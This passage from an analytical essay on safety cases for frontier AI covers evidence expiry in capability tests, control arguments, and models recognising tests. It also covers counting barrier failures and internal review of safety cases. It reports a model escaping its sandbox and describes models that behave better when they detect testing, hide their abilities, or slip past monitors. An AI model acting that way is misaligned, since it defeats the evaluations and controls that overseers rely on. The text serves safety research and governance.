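In the first tests, the model fails all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

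0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%,

so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. But training continues, and the developer thinks that the rate could double every two weeks. It could therefore reach 10% in two weeks, which means the evidence expires then and the developer must repeat the tests.

After one week, an engineer gives the model a simple tool for keeping notes on what it has tried. With the notes, it breaks into the practice network in 2 of 20 attempts. The developer should not combine these results with the first 60 attempts, which are weak evidence of what the model can do with notes. Combining them would give 2 successes in 80 attempts, or 2.5%, which would seem well within the limit. The new attempts alone give a rate of 10%, and the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 28%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim.

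The developer now checks which decisions depended on the claim and finds three: to continue training, to let staff use the model on computers with internet access, and to plan a release. It pauses the training run, disconnects the model from the internet and postpones the release. It also considers banning the note-taking tool, but users could easily build their own after release.

Raising the limit to 30% would preserve the original claim only formally, so it is better to argue that the restrictions around the model are strong enough than that the model is too weak. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, and it needs different evidence. For example, a separate team tells the model to try to escape from its sandbox 100 times, and the monitor catches 99 of the attempts. The team then finds out why the monitor missed the other one and corrects the fault.

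Another doubt in the dissent report is that an escape testers have ordered may be easier to detect than one the model attempts by itself. The developer can't settle this yet, so it resumes training without an internet connection, keeps the model away from other staff and adds the doubt to the list of assurance deficits.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The dissenter's doubt is part of a larger problem, which is that tests support a safety case only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes the worst case, in which AI systems hide their true abilities and objectives while pursuing misaligned goals. Even without such scheming, test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when a task looks like a test.

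Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. But if it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 tests are informative, and the chance falls to about 26%. A developer who sees 3,000 clean results without knowing that the model recognised most of the tests may be far too confident that it is safe.

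One reply is to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI asks teams to track this in its guidelines, according to 卜. The share of tests that a model recognises could then become an assurance variable, and if it rose from 10% to 90%, the test results should carry much less weight in the safety case. This works only if recognition leaves a trace, such as a comment in the model's reasoning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report concerns that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

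Developers can also collect evidence from real work, as OpenAI did in July. An engineer's ordinary request gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although the model might still detect that it is being monitored. But the developer learns about a problem only after it has happened, so it has to limit access enough to keep any harm small.

A third reply is to rely on restrictions that should work whatever the model intends. A model without a network connection can't attack a distant computer, even if it behaved deceptively in every test. But restrictions have flaws too, as the July model's escape from its sandbox showed. Developers would have to test them against each more capable model, and a model that hid its abilities could make the restrictions look stronger than they are.

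### Harms too rare to count

Developers can't confirm that a frontier model is safe by counting catastrophes, because confirming a very low risk takes too many uneventful operations. An airport, for example, would need millions of uneventful taxi operations. Denney and Pai's answer was to count failures of the barriers that prevent accidents. A frontier AI developer could likewise count attempts to leave a sandbox, misbehaviour that the monitor missed and alerts that staff answered late.

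These counts can show that something is getting worse. If missed misbehaviour doubled after a change in training, the developer would have a good reason to pause. The counts are less useful for showing that the total risk is acceptable, because nobody has a tested model of how an escape from a sandbox leads to thousands of deaths, whereas engineers know how an aircraft that strays from the centreline ends up off the runway. The counts also go out of date quickly, because a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor never did.

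Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than missing data. Safety engineers first separate the system from its environment, then usually argue that it is safe in specified conditions and for its intended use. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems that are also studied in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with how intelligent, goal-directed systems work.

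The sandbox escape shows why even the first step, defining the system, is difficult. A developer may define it as the model inside its sandbox, but that definition becomes wrong if the model gets out. A dynamic safety case can record such uncertainties and restrict the model's use until researchers understand them better. This is a reasonable way to manage a limited research run, but a weaker basis for giving a powerful model to millions of people, because the scientific problems remain unsolved.

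### Developers that judge their own cases

The people who decide whether a frontier safety case is convincing usually work for the company that wants to train or release the model. At OpenAI, internal advisers can ask for more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision on release. Even an independent reviewer can approve a safety case without reading it, as happened with the Nimrod.

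OpenAI's guidelines address this problem with the dissent report and individual vetoes. The vetoes help more when the leaders judge independently. If each of three leaders has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 66%. If they all rely on the same summary and face the same pressure to continue, that chance may be little higher than 30%. The dissent report could improve it by giving the leaders a second account of the evidence.

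The guidelines also hold the senior leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously. But these leaders include the head of research, who may also help review the case and so could be judging a run on which their own success depends.

Outside scrutiny is another reply. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. Anthropic's trust can request an external review. In September 2026, OpenAI also began publishing accounts of misbehaviour by its models, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can compare such reports with the company's claims about its models, although the company still chooses much of what they see.

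Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even outside auditors would be enough. The essay criticises a plan to make companies halt development if auditors find their safety case for releasing a model unconvincing. Westover argues that blocking dangerous releases may come too late and does nothing about other dangers, such as theft of a company's research. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so decisions would rest on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to continue. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

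Safety cases for training runs answer part of the first objection, because a company can stop before the dangerous model is finished, but they don't answer the second. Frequent revision could make that problem worse, since each new finding gives the company another chance to argue that the risk is still acceptable. A company can reduce this danger by setting its limits before the results arrive, as with the 10% limit in the hacking example, and by giving someone outside the company the power to stop a run. Under the reported guidelines, auditors can examine the safety case, but everyone named as having a veto is an OpenAI leader.
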